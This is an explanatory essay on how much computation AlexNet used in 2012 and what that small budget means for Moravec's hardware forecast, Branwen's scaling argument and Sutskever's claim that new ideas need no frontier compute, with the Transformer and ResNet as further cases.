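# AlexNet on two gaming GPUs: what its small computing budget shows about new ideas in AI

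## What was trained on two gaming graphics cards in 2012, and in what sense it was small

AlexNet is a neural network that identifies objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, then a graduate student at the University of Toronto, built it in 2011 and 2012 with a fellow student, Ilya Sutskever, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. In the autumn of 2012 it won ImageNet, an annual image recognition contest, by more than ten percentage points. After that win, leading computer vision papers went from almost never using neural networks to almost always using them, so people usually date the deep learning boom from it. Krizhevsky trained the network at home on two gaming graphics cards. The essayist Gwern Branwen and Sutskever have each drawn lessons from this small computing budget about where progress in AI comes from. Those lessons depend on how much computation the cards provided and what it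 was small compared with.

### The contest

ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million labelled photographs in roughly 22,000 categories. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, began the project in 2006. Her group gathered pictures from the web, took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, and paid gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label the pictures. When it was completed in 2009, ImageNet was several orders of magnitude larger than any earlier image dataset, according to Hsu (2025) in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, written for the Computer History Museum. Hinton reviewed the text of Hsu's account, and Krizhevsky supplied clarifications.

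The contest, which Li started in 2010, uses part of the collection: 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, with 50,000 more for validation and 150,000 for the test. A program may offer five labels for each test image, and its "top-5 error" is the share of images whose correct label is not among the five. The best entry in 2010 had a top-5 error of 28.2%, and the best result anyone had since published on the same test was 25.7%. Progress had become slow for systems of this kind, which passed hand-designed measurements of edges and textures to a fairly simple classifier.

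### The network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights (also called parameters), adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. In training, the network processes an image and produces a guess at its label (the forward pass). The program then compares the guess with the right label, works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the weights slightly. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, and most of the calculations do not depend on one another. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip built to draw images, which also takes many independent calculations. A GPU can spread such work over hundreds of parallel cores, according to *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning.

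AlexNet has eight layers with weights, 650,000 artificial neurons and 60 million parameters. The first five layers are convolutional, meaning that each slides a set of small filters across the image, using the same few weights to look for the same pattern everywhere. The first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square. In the last three layers, every neuron connects to every neuron of the layer before, and the final layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. Most of the parameters are in these last three layers, but depth mattered more than the parameter count suggests. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that removing any one of the middle convolutional layers, each with no more than 1% of the parameters, lowered first-guess accuracy by about two percentage points.

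Several design choices affected computing time. AlexNet's neurons output zero for any negative input and leave positive inputs unchanged, where older networks used a smooth curve that flattens at both ends. In a trial on a small image dataset, a four-layer network with the simpler neurons reached 25% training error six times faster than one with traditional neurons. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with networks this large using the older kind. To improve accuracy, they also used dropout, which switches off each neuron in two layers at random, with probability one half, so that the network cannot rely on particular combinations of neurons and memorise its training images. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. The team also enlarged the training set 2,048-fold with shifted and mirrored crops of its images. This took no GPU time, because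 the computer's ordinary processor prepared each batch while the GPUs trained on the previous one.

### Fitting it onto two cards

The cards were Nvidia GTX 580s with 3 GB of memory each. AlexNet's 60 million weights would fit easily into that, but training needs much more memory because it also stores the pending corrections to the weights and every layer's outputs for a whole batch of 128 images, which the backward pass uses again. Training took up about 2 GB on each card, so the whole network would not have fit on one.

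Krizhevsky therefore split the network in two, putting half the filters of each convolutional layer on each card. The cards exchanged results only for the third layer and the three fully connected layers, which read the outputs of both halves. The second, fourth and fifth layers read only the outputs on their own card. This kept communication between the cards to an acceptable fraction of the computation. The split network trained slightly faster than a one-card network with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, and its top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower.

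Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images. Three times, when the error on the validation images stopped falling, the team manually cut the size of the weight adjustments by a factor of ten.

### The entry that won

The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks and had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. A single network of the design just described had an error of 18.2%, and averaging five of them lowered it to 16.4%. The other two networks had an extra convolutional layer, and the team trained them on the full 15 million images and all 22,000 categories before adjusting them to the contest's 1,000. One of these had an error of 16.6% on its own.

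The network people usually describe, trained for five or six days on two cards, would have won the competition by eight points on its own. The second card added so little that a one-card version would probably have won too.

The five or six days don't include the search for a design that worked. Hsu writes that in 2011 Sutskever, who believed that neural networks would improve with more data, persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky already had fast GPU code for convolutional networks, written for a much smaller dataset, and he extended it to run on several GPUs. The computer was in his bedroom at his parents' house, and for about a year he kept changing the network's settings and retraining it until it beat its competitors. Hinton told the museum, in summary, that Sutskever thought they should do it and Krizhevsky made it work.

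Others had trained neural networks on GPUs before AlexNet. Chellapilla and colleagues did so with a convolutional network in 2006. In 2009 Raina and colleagues at Stanford trained a network of 100 million parameters on a GPU, more than AlexNet has. Dan Cireşan and colleagues, in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, built a convolutional network on GPUs, later called DanNet, that won four image recognition contests starting in 2011. Krizhevsky and colleagues cite this work and call their own two-card layout "somewhat similar" to it. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, prefer to start the deep learning era in 2010 because of such cases. But DanNet won on smaller datasets, and Hsu judges that its wins did not change the field. AlexNet added a result on a large and difficult test where computer vision researchers were already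 competing.

### Counting the operations

The work in a training run is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, and one TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s. The total FLOP used to train a model is its training compute.

For AlexNet the sum is short. One forward pass for one image takes about 1.43 billion FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much again, because, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, each layer has to work out two things: how the error depends on its weights, and how it depends on its inputs. Each costs about as much as the forward pass, so the total is three times the forward figure:

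1.43 × 10⁹ FLOP × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ images × 90 passes ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The hardware provides a check on the operation count. Each card had a peak speed of 1.58 TFLOP/s, so two of them running at that speed for five and a half days could have done about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training the network used about 31% of that. This proportion is normal because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and Epoch AI suggests about 30% for work on several GPUs. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives similar estimates from both methods, with 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP from counting operations and 5 × 10¹⁷ from GPU time at an assumed 33% of peak.

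These figures are for one network. Training the five ordinary networks in the contest entry comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about four weeks on the two cards. For each of the other two networks, every pass through the 15 million images would add at least 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Ninety passes would have occupied the cards for more than two months per network, so the team presumably ran fewer passes or used other machines as well.

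The year of tuning counts as experimental compute, which is all the computing used in research, including trial runs and failures. Nobody seems to have published a figure for it. If the bedroom computer had run nonstop for a year at the same pace, it would have completed about 66 training runs and used about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is an upper limit for one machine, and more than sixty times the figure usually quoted for AlexNet.

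### Small compared with what

The equipment was cheap. A GTX 580 cost about $500 when it came out, so the pair cost about $1,000. Assuming the cards had a working life of three years, five and a half days of their time cost about $5 plus electricity. This leaves out the labels and a year of work by someone with a rare talent for GPU programming. Krizhevsky could train a network cheaply because others had already paid for the labels. ImageNet took Li's group about three years, and even at an illustrative price of one cent per picture, its 15 million labels would cost $150,000, or 150 times the price of the cards.

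Two GPUs was also a small number, though an ordinary one for people who used GPUs at the time. Most of the results from 2012 to 2014 that OpenAI examined used between one and eight. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011), presented at a conference in 2012, describes a Google network of a billion parameters that was trained for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. The network learned from 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, and one of its neurons came to respond to human faces. In 2024, Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B took 16,384 GPUs to train, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models and their computing.

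AlexNet's training compute is tiny compared with that of recent models. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, took 100 million times as much, according to an Our World in Data text in Human Progress' *Training computation of notable AI has doubled every six months*. The online table *Compute-intensive models* estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.64 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a billion times AlexNet's total. At the average speeds Epoch AI gives, a typical research GPU of 2021 could repeat AlexNet's whole training run in a little over an hour.

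Whether AlexNet was small for 2012 depends on how it compares with frontier scale, the largest training compute or hardware in use anywhere at a given date. The table below compares the figure for one AlexNet network with Epoch AI's estimates for systems from the surrounding years.

| System | Date | Processors | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KN-LM, language model | June 2007 | 400 | 7.7 × 10¹⁷ |
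| SB-LM, language model | June 2007 | 1,500 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Convolutional network from the Swiss laboratory | July 2011 | 4 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| AlexNet, one network | September 2012 | 2 | 4.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| DistBelief language model | January 2013 | 180 | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |

AlexNet took about 18 times the compute of the Swiss network of the year before, on half as many chips. The two systems from 2007 used between 1.7 and 3 times as much as AlexNet, but they are statistical tables of word sequences, not neural networks, so they are not closely related to it. The smaller gap could also be an estimation error, since even the records that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to milestone models, counting only final training runs, and estimated that a typical one used around 10¹⁷ FLOP at the start of 2012. AlexNet used more than that, even allowing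 for some growth during the year.

The training compute of Google's 2012 network is harder to estimate. Its weights are not shared across the image as a convolutional network's are, so each of the billion weights is used in one multiplication and one addition per image on the forward pass. With the backward pass, that makes 6 billion FLOP per image, and 6 × 10¹⁶ for one pass through the 10 million images. Eight passes would match AlexNet, but the cluster could have done far more. If each core peaked at 10 to 20 billion FLOP/s, a plausible range for server processors of the time, and worked at the 17% of peak that OpenAI assumes for such chips, three days would yield roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, some 15 to 30 times AlexNet's total. It is unclear how much of that capacity went into useful arithmetic, because Le and colleagues had to spread each copy of the network over 169 machines and keep five copies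 in step through a separate set of servers, and that communication takes time. The cluster had 8,000 cores for each of AlexNet's two cards, but its peak speed was only about 50 to 100 times that of the two cards together.

AlexNet was therefore near frontier scale for its date, though probably not at the top. Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one among the ten with the most training compute at the time of its release, and on these figures only two or three earlier systems had used more than AlexNet. It was also large for its field. Le and colleagues put other large networks in the literature at around 10 million parameters, a sixth of AlexNet's size. A student could train a model near the frontier with $1,000 of equipment because few people were yet spending much on training neural networks, and because gaming cards were a very cheap way to do the arithmetic that training required.

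Krizhevsky and colleagues described AlexNet as one of the largest convolutional networks anyone had trained. They wrote that its size was limited mainly by the memory of the GPUs of the time and by how long they were willing to train it. Their results had improved as they made the network larger and trained it longer, and they expected further gains "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

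## Moravec's forecast of affordable computing and Gwern's reading of AlexNet

In 1998 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that AI would advance quickly once ordinary researchers could afford powerful computers. Gwern Branwen sees AlexNet's two gaming cards as a sign that the prediction was coming true. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, measures computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The argument has four premises:

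1. Matching overall human performance takes about 100 million MIPS.
2. AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines.
3. Owners of the largest computers will keep them for physics and similar work, so AI research "must wait for the power to become more affordable".
4. An affordable machine is one that costs about $1,000, and such machines will reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s.

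Moravec based his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain on the retina, which sends the brain about a million signals, each indicating an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, some ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to compute one such signal. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large. Moravec compared his estimate with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so he rated it at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov might plausibly use his brain at one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess. This is a weak check on the estimate because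 nobody had independently measured Kasparov's efficiency.

The evidence that hardware determines how fast AI progresses is mostly historical. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, because budgets shrank as fast as computing got cheaper. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, traces the fall from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. By 1990 a 1 MIPS machine cost $1,000 and researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper, so the computing power available to each program began to double every year. Soon robots were driving across country and programs were recognising speech. Moravec also noticed that methods changed as computers got faster. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text used hand-made detectors for parts of letters, but past 100 MIPS they could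 learn unusual typefaces from examples. AlexNet later made the same switch, from hand-made detectors to learning from examples, for photographs.

Moravec arrived at the $1,000 threshold late. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls imagining in 1974 a ten-year project on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer to be enough, by the mid-1980s a $10,000 machine, and in the 1990s a $1,000 one. He lowered the price as he lost hope that anyone would pay more. The threshold is therefore a guess about funding, and it could be wrong even if his estimate of the brain's computing power is right.

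### Branwen's reading

Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* is mainly about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, announced in May of that year. The scaling hypothesis is the view that simple neural networks become more intelligent mainly by growing in size, data and compute. On this view, the main obstacle for decades was that nobody ran the networks at a large enough scale. According to Branwen, Moravec forecast that affordable machines would reach computing power between that of a lizard's brain and a mouse's in the 2010s. AlexNet appeared in 2012 and ran on a computer that cost perhaps $1,500, including its two GPUs.

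Much faster machines already existed, and Branwen uses Moravec's third premise to explain why they played no part. In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray joked that supercomputers ought to be showing human intelligence any day, and concluded that researchers were missing something fundamental. Branwen replies that no owner of a supercomputer would have tied it up for years while someone worked out how to train neural networks on it. The essay also quotes Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, on building a neural network as a graduate student in about 1981. He and his fellow students gave up after it ran overnight and for another day without settling on an answer. Branwen estimates that a 2020 GPU could do the same arithmetic in under a millisecond.

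Branwen argues that if $1,000 of hardware was enough for all the leading AI research of about 2010, then the methods of the time were too limited to benefit from more, so the small budgets are nothing to admire. AlexNet does not fit this argument well, since its makers expected it to improve with faster GPUs and more data.

The essay also lists Moravec among the "diehard connectionists" (connectionism is an older name for neural network research). But in a 1998 reply to commentators on his paper, he wrote that designs more specialised than neural nets seemed far superior for robots, because the brain is built from very slow components and computers are not. AlexNet therefore supports his claim about hardware but counts against his preference for specialised designs.

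### Checking the numbers

Moravec's paper gives a price of $1,000 for 1 MIPS in 1990 and a doubling time of 12 months for the late 1990s. Doubling every year from 1990 to 2012 gives 2²², or about 4.2 million, MIPS per $1,000. That growth is faster than his forecast requires, since a $1,000 machine would have passed 100 million MIPS by 2017. In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, written for the research project AI Impacts, Grace (2015) reads his graph as reaching about 2.3 million MIPS per $1,000 in 2015. Halving that once for each year back to 2012 gives about 290,000.

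AlexNet's cards had a combined peak of 3.2 TFLOP/s and cost about $1,000. The two units differ, since MIPS count every instruction a processor carries out and not only arithmetic. Counting one instruction as one FLOP gives 3.2 million MIPS. Grace uses a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom fitted to real computers in 2008:

millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

It puts the cards at about 8 million MIPS. The table compares these figures with a third trend, from data on ordinary processors summarised in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). In those data, $1,000 bought about 200 MIPS in 2000 and 630,000 in 2014.

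| Basis | MIPS per $1,000 in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Moravec's 1990 price, doubling every year | 4.2 million |
| Moravec's graph, as Grace reads it | 290,000 |
| Ordinary processors, trend for 2000 to 2014 | 200,000 |
| AlexNet's cards at peak, one FLOP per instruction | 3.2 million |
| AlexNet's cards at peak, Sandberg and Bostrom's formula | 8 million |
| AlexNet's cards at the speed they achieved in training, one FLOP per instruction | 1 million |

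The cards come close to the steepest projection and are well above the graph. Ordinary processors fell about twentyfold short of that projection, so the match with AlexNet depends on graphics chips. Moravec noticed the slowdown himself. Grace reports that in 2009 he put a home computer at about 10,000 MIPS and expected to wait another 20 or 30 years for human-level machines. In 1998 the systems architect Dan Clemmensen suggested to him that specialised hardware might bring brain-level power sooner. Moravec agreed that it sometimes helped and gave graphics hardware as an example, but he thought the advantage might be "fleeting".

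The cards also fell far short on memory. Moravec thought that a well-balanced computer has about one megabyte for each MIPS, and that machines with less are fast but can run only small programs. By that ratio, AlexNet's cards, at 3.2 million MIPS, should have had 3.2 million megabytes. They had about 6,000, and this limited the size of the network.

The comparison with animals depends on whether one counts training the network or running it. A mouse's brain is about a thousandth the size of a human's, which puts it at 100,000 MIPS on Moravec's scale. The cards that trained AlexNet were at least ten times faster than that, the top of the lizard-to-mouse range. Running the trained network takes much less computing power. At ten images a second, the rate Moravec gives for the retina, AlexNet needs about 14 billion FLOP/s, or very roughly 14,000 MIPS. That is more than the 1,000 MIPS or so he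 assigned to a guppy and less than the 100,000 of a mouse. It is also close to the 10,000 MIPS he gives for finding three-dimensional objects in clutter.

This is a better fit than the one Branwen highlights, but it is still a loose test because the units are uncertain by a factor of several and the window is a decade wide. An AlexNet in 2018 would have fit too. Moravec also never predicted that the breakthrough would come in image classification.

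### Whose computer sets the pace

The journal that published Moravec's paper also published an exchange with its critics. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked which computer the second premise referred to. If the typical researcher's computer determines how fast AI advances, then dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers should speed up AI. If the largest computer available to any researcher determines it, Moravec had to show that this computer's power had also stayed flat from 1960 to 1990, which he had not done.

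Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a supercomputer and that the cheaper substitutes had been disappointing. In 1992 he had tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine, a parallel computer with 4,096 small processors. The processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

He then offered a simple model in which the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations get human-level AI in year 20, when a workstation reaches 100 million MIPS. If seven-eighths of them lose their jobs and the other 125 each get eight times the computing, the hardware is ready in year 17. With ten researchers and a supercomputer for each, it is ready in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, because many contributions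 depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson answered that the model was incomplete without a rule for how discoveries depend on both people and machines. He noted that if adding researchers never lowered their productivity, the best plan would be to stop work at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

AlexNet gives some support to the lottery-ticket view. The turning point came from a student who could keep retraining his network on cards that any laboratory could buy. If progress depended mainly on having the largest machine, it would more likely have come from Google's 16,000-core network. The comparison is imperfect because Google's network learned from unlabelled pictures, which is a harder problem. Google's cluster is also evidence against the third premise, because it shows that by 2011 at least one company was willing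 to use a very large computer for neural networks.

Hanson also objected that the fields in which progress had followed computer speed, such as chess and speech recognition, were ones that many AI researchers avoided because they seemed limited by speed. Those researchers worked on problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and faster machines would not necessarily help with those. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both fast computers and terabytes of knowledge. AlexNet's success doesn't settle this, because image recognition was limited by speed from the start. GPT-3 is better evidence for Moravec, since it picked up a great deal of general knowledge by learning to predict text.

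### Forecasting from the brain

The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, another of the 1998 commentators, doubted that the retina could represent the whole brain, because it is flat and highly optimised while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Using this smaller ratio would lower Moravec's estimate to between 1 and 10 million MIPS, but Sandberg mistakenly concluded that the estimate might be 10 to 100 times too low. His separate estimate, based on the number of signals passing between groups of neurons in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS.

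Moravec defended the use of volume by arguing that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one, so computation should scale with the amount of tissue. He accepted that the retina might be either more or less efficient than the rest of the brain.

An error of this size matters little while computing power doubles every year, because a hundredfold error then shifts the date by less than seven years. But AI Impacts found that from about 2011 to 2017 the cheapest hardware was improving at a rate of only tenfold every 10 to 16 years. At that rate, the same error shifts the date by 20 to 32 years.

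Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argues that brains and AI programs use computation in such different ways that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would date the arrival of AI to the year when computers could first draw 20 watts. How much computing AI needs depends on what its designers know, which changes over time.

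Moravec had given a partial answer in 1998, when the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch objected that machines needed the right structure as well as speed. Moravec asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. Its brain is a thousand times too small, and by his estimate the computers used in AI had been a hundred million times too weak. He thought no design could make up for a shortfall that large. He also argued that engineers could find a path to the right structure, because evolution had found one to intelligence through small steps that were each useful.

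Branwen defends Moravec's forecast on its track record, since Moravec expected rapid progress when most experts did not, and it came. But that record supports only part of the forecast. Moravec did not need to know how much computing a brain does to predict that AI would progress faster once researchers had far more than 1 MIPS. He needed that estimate to predict when machines would match people, and AlexNet is no evidence about that. AlexNet's design supports Yudkowsky's point that knowledge changes how much computing is needed, since its simpler neurons made training much faster.

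### Spending after 2012

The $1,000 threshold drew criticism early. David Villa, another commentator in 1998, asked why nobody would spend $20 million to show that human-level AI was possible, when physicists spent far more to test their theories. Moravec answered that the true cost would be hundreds of millions and that too few people expected it to pay off. He said physicists had been in the same position until the atomic bomb. In a post, the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, priced a brain-level machine built from Nvidia's Tesla GPUs at $25,000 to $250,000.

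Grace argues that the price threshold should be about $1 million. A $1,000 machine that did a person's job for 40 hours a week over a few years would cost 16 cents an hour, far below any wage, so buyers would pay much more. Raising the threshold a thousandfold makes the forecast date a little over a decade earlier. This makes the forecast easier to test, and the evidence is against it. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, suitable hardware became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009, and by 2015 it cost about $3 an hour. No human-level AI appeared at either date, so hardware of that speed was not sufficient.

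The $1,000 forecast was nearly right about speed. By Grace's conversion, 100 million MIPS is about 30 TFLOP/s, and in September 2020 Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3080, a gaming card with roughly that peak speed, for $699. The card has only 10 gigabytes of memory, though, which is one ten-thousandth of what Moravec thought a brain needed.

By then the leading systems no longer ran on one or two gaming cards. *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts GPT-3's training at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 680,000 times AlexNet's total. At the rate AI Impacts measured, computing would have become three to six times cheaper over those eight years. Even if chips designed for neural networks made it another ten times cheaper, developers must have increased their spending per training run more than 10,000-fold. Branwen's estimate of about $5 million for GPT-3, against some $5 of card time for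 AlexNet, is consistent with this. The essay calls GPT-3 cheap by the standards of governments and large companies, which is a different sense of "affordable" from the one it applies to AlexNet a few lines earlier.

This growth counts against the $1,000 version of the forecast less than it might seem, because Moravec set that price for the computer that runs the AI, not the one that trains it. He expected "big computers at the factory", perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own, to process large training sets and copy the results into many cheaper machines. GPT-3 followed this pattern. Training it cost millions of dollars, while generating 100 pages of text used a few cents' worth of electricity, although the hardware cost far more than $1,000.

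The third premise was less accurate, because AI research had to wait for affordable computing only until it had a result, such as AlexNet, that persuaded companies to pay for more. Moravec partly expected this. He told Villa that a market for household robots might bring in investment "dwarfing any government program", and he told Hanson that Microsoft or another company might decide to give its researchers much more computing power. But he chose to wait for 2020 rather than campaign for a crash project, reasoning that computing power grows exponentially with time and only linearly with money. He did not account for spending growing exponentially too. Doubling every year for eight years would have multiplied the computing behind AlexNet by 256, but companies multiplied it by hundreds of thousands.

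## Sutskever's argument that a new idea can be proved without the largest computers

Thirteen years after AlexNet, Ilya Sutskever used it to argue that a research company doesn't need the biggest computers. He had left his job as OpenAI's chief scientist in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which had far less money than its main rivals. On 25 November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether new research would still take enormous amounts of computing, in an interview titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

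Sutskever divided the recent history of AI into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. In the first, people tried many things and looked for interesting results. In the second, companies mostly scaled up one method, pre-training, in which a neural network learns from a huge body of text. They liked it because more data and compute reliably gave a better model, while money spent on research might produce nothing. He thought AI was returning to research, "just with big computers", because the supply of text is finite and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

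Research can stall for lack of good ideas, or for lack of the computing and engineering to test them. Sutskever says that some researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but only enough computing for very small demonstrations, which convinced nobody. He argues that computers are now so large that it is "not obvious that you need that much more compute to prove some idea". AlexNet used two GPUs, and the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used between 8 and 64. He also mentions ResNet, an image recognition network from 2015, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. He concludes that research needs some computing, but that it is "far from obvious" that it needs the largest amount ever.

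Sutskever also says that more computing does help to build the best system, especially when every company works within the same paradigm, because computing then becomes one of the main differences between them.

AlexNet is the weakest of Sutskever's examples. He calls the two GPUs "the total amount of compute used for it", but that leaves out a year of trial runs and the seven networks in the winning entry. Even one training run was near frontier scale for 2012, and no student could afford a run near frontier scale today.

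The 1990s premise also implies that an idea needs some minimum amount of computing before it convinces people, and this minimum may rise. AlexNet convinced people by beating every other entry in a contest. If a new method has to beat the best existing systems, the computing needed to prove it grows as those systems grow. Sutskever's argument is more likely to hold for ideas that show an advantage over older methods with the same modest amount of computing.

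### The Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer as a translation system. Most earlier translation networks were recurrent and read a sentence one word at a time. Each step needed the result of the previous one, so much of a GPU's parallel hardware went unused.

The Transformer processes all the words together. For each word it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies each query by every key to score how relevant the words are to one another, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values:

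Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing so large that learning slows down. A recurrent layer takes as many successive steps as there are words, while the attention calculation takes a fixed number. Nearly all of this calculation is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly.

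Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The base model took 12 hours and the big one three and a half days. They estimated training compute from the running time, assuming that each GPU sustained 9.5 TFLOP/s. For the big model this gives:

8 GPUs × 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 302,400 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is 50 times AlexNet's figure, but the estimate is probably too high because it assumes 9.5 TFLOP/s, about 90% of the chip's peak speed. At 30% of peak speed, which Epoch AI suggests, the total would be about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The estimates for rival systems also rest on running times and assumed chip speeds, so the comparison between systems is more reliable than the totals. The table gives translation quality in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Higher scores are better. An ensemble combines several trained networks.

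| System | BLEU, English to German | FLOP | BLEU, English to French | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| GNMT, Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional system | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.2 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
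| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

These results support Sutskever's argument well. In German, the base model beat the best ensemble with about a twentieth of its compute. In French, the base model scored below the older systems, but the big model beat the best ensemble with about a fiftieth of its compute. Both models were far below frontier scale. By OpenAI's estimate, the Go program AlphaGo Zero, also from 2017, took about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or about 6,000 times as much as the big Transformer.

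The final runs were only part of the work. Vaswani and colleagues credit their co-author Niki Parmar with testing "countless model variants", and they published results for 18 variants of the base model. If each took 12 hours, those 18 would have occupied the machine for about nine days.

"Attention Is All You Need" describes no run on more than eight GPUs. Sutskever says that no single experiment in the Transformer work used more than 64 GPUs of 2017, which he guesses would be like "two GPUs of today". One H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia announced in 2022, has a peak speed of about 1,000 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and 64 P100s equal about 1.4 H100s at that precision. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is more precise but slower, a P100 reaches about 10.6 TFLOP/s, and 64 of them equal about ten H100s. Developers now do most training at 16 bits or fewer, so his guess is about right.

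### ResNet and o1

ResNet is an even clearer case of an idea that researchers could test with little computing power. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) investigated why adding layers to an already deep network made it worse. On ImageNet, a plain 34-layer network got 28.5% of its first guesses wrong, against 27.9% for an 18-layer one. The deeper network also did worse on the training images, so memorisation was not the cause. In principle, the extra layers could have passed their input along unchanged and done no harm, but training failed to find that solution.

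The remedy was a shortcut around every few layers that adds their input x to their output:

y = F(x) + x

The layers now only have to learn the change F(x), and they can pass the input through unchanged by setting F(x) to zero. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network stayed at 27.9%. The shortcuts in this test added no weights and almost no arithmetic, so extra computing cannot explain the gain. He and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks they trained on two GPUs using CIFAR-10, a set of small images.

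Their largest ImageNet network had 152 layers and needed 11.3 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, against 19.6 billion for VGG-19, a leading network of the year before. If each step counts as two FLOP and training ran for the maximum of 600,000 batches of 256 images, the total is:

22.6 × 10⁹ FLOP × 3 × 256 × 600,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is over 20 times AlexNet's compute, but less than a tenth of what GNMT used for French a year later. On its own, the network had a top-5 error of 4.5% on the validation images, lower than any earlier ensemble's on the test images. An ensemble of six won the 2015 contest with 3.6%. He and colleagues still chose a building block that needed less computation for their deepest networks, out of concern for "the training time that we can afford".

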